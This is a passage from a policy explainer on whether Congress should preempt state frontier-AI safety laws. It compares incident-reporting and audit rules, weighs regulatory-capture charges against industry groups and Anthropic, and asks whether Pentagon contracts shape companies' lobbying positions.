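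This argument is weak against SB 53 and the RAISE Act, whose main duties apply only to large developers. These two laws already mostly leave start-ups alone, which is what Representative Scott Franklin praised the FRONTIER Act for doing in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026). The argument is stronger against broad laws such as Connecticut's, which affect many more businesses.

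CCIA estimates that preempting state AI laws would benefit the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue, which depends on the group's own guess that businesses would adopt AI faster without those laws.

#### One national rule can be stricter

A federal ceiling could be higher than any state's present rules. The June draft shows how mixed the result can be:

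| | California | New York | Illinois | June federal draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline to report a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 15 days |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $3 million for a repeat violation | $3 million for a repeat violation | $1 million per violation per day |
| Notable extra duty | Anonymous channel for staff | Ownership filings | Independent audits | Audits every six months by licensed auditors |

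The federal draft's greatest strength was its audit rules. In Illinois, the company chooses and pays its own auditor, so Bullock expects auditors to compete by causing as little trouble as possible. The federal draft would have required auditors to be licensed and let the Commerce Department set rules on conflicts of interest. The department could also have set minimum standards for published frameworks, which might have made xAI write a better one. However, the draft left unclear what would happen if an auditor found a company's safeguards inadequate.

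The prospect of stricter national rules is a good reason to pass a federal law, but not to make that law a ceiling that stops states from going further. Congress could require the same audits as a floor and let New York keep its 72-hour deadline. The strongest reason for a ceiling would be a state rule that made the federal one impossible to follow, and ordinary preemption already deals with such conflicts.

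#### States can't control the military anyway

A state can't tell the Pentagon how to use a model, whether or not Congress preempts state AI laws. SB 53, for example, would not prohibit the Pentagon from using a model to profile the residents of an American city. Preemption would therefore change very little about what the military may do, and critics who connect the two usually overstate the link.

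State law can provide a useful but indirect check on the military's suppliers, though. A laboratory may build its government and public models from the same system, so the framework and incident reports that California requires can reveal weaknesses that also matter to soldiers. State whistleblower protection covers some of the engineers who build these models, but it doesn't allow them to reveal classified information.

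### Who is capturing whom?

Regulatory capture happens when rules come to serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. A company can benefit from weak rules that let it do as it likes, or from demanding rules that its smaller rivals can't afford to follow. Critics accuse Leading the Future of seeking weak rules and Anthropic of seeking demanding ones.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, a government power to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026).

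The charge is plausible. Anthropic already has the staff to write risk assessments, and a newcomer might have to hire them. If every laboratory has to wait 90 days, the leaders also keep their places. But if the wait applies only to the strongest models, it delays the leaders while smaller rivals catch up. Whether the charge is right therefore depends more on who has to wait than on Amodei's motives.

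A more serious problem with his plan is that it could increase the executive's power over laboratories. An official who can block a laboratory's training has more power over it than any customer does, and could use that power to get better contract terms for the government. To prevent this, Congress would need to separate that official from the Pentagon and give the laboratory a quick appeal.

Sacks's side is open to the same charge. Fortune (2025) reported that Leading the Future was expected to follow his approach to regulation when it began. The White House later asked Congress for roughly the light national standard that the network's donors wanted. Officials may simply agree with those donors, just as Amodei may sincerely fear his own technology.

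Opponents of preemption have interests too. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, called the June draft a "generational mistake." He also leads a super PAC in the Public First network, whose main known donor is Anthropic. His objection that the federal audit system would take years to develop is still sound, and anyone can check it against the bill.

### Do Pentagon contracts affect lobbying?

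A company might support the administration's AI policy to protect its government contracts, or officials might reward companies that already supported the policy by giving them contracts. Good evidence of a link would be an email that mentions both the contract and the policy, a change in a company's position soon after an award, or a consistent difference in position between Pentagon suppliers and similar companies that don't supply the Pentagon.

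| Company | Agreement for classified networks | Position or activity on state rules |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Sought relief from state bills; its president funds Leading the Future |
| Google | Yes | Belongs to CCIA, which supports preemption |
| xAI | Yes, through SpaceX | Published a minimal SB 53 framework |
| Anthropic | Supplier until the 2026 ban | Opposed the moratorium; funds Public First |
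| Meta | Not among the eight | Belongs to CCIA; has its own election committees |
| Perplexity | Not among the eight | Gave $100,000 to Leading the Future |

The dates don't support a link between a company's Pentagon work and its position on state AI laws, even though the laboratory that the Pentagon excluded also pays for the campaign for stronger rules. OpenAI asked for relief from state laws three months before its first Pentagon agreement began. Anthropic opposed the moratorium while its models were already in military use, and it endorsed SB 53 two months after winning the same kind of Pentagon award as OpenAI. Meta and Perplexity side with the industry but are not among the Pentagon's eight classified suppliers.

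No public evidence shows that a Pentagon contract changed a company's position on preemption. But six companies are too few for a reliable comparison, and a company that hopes for a contract may adjust its politics long before it wins one. The four prototype agreements also give the laboratories regular meetings with officials about AI strategy, and the public has no record of whether state laws came up. Records of those meetings, together with the companies' lobbying reports for the same months, would be a much better test than the campaign donations.
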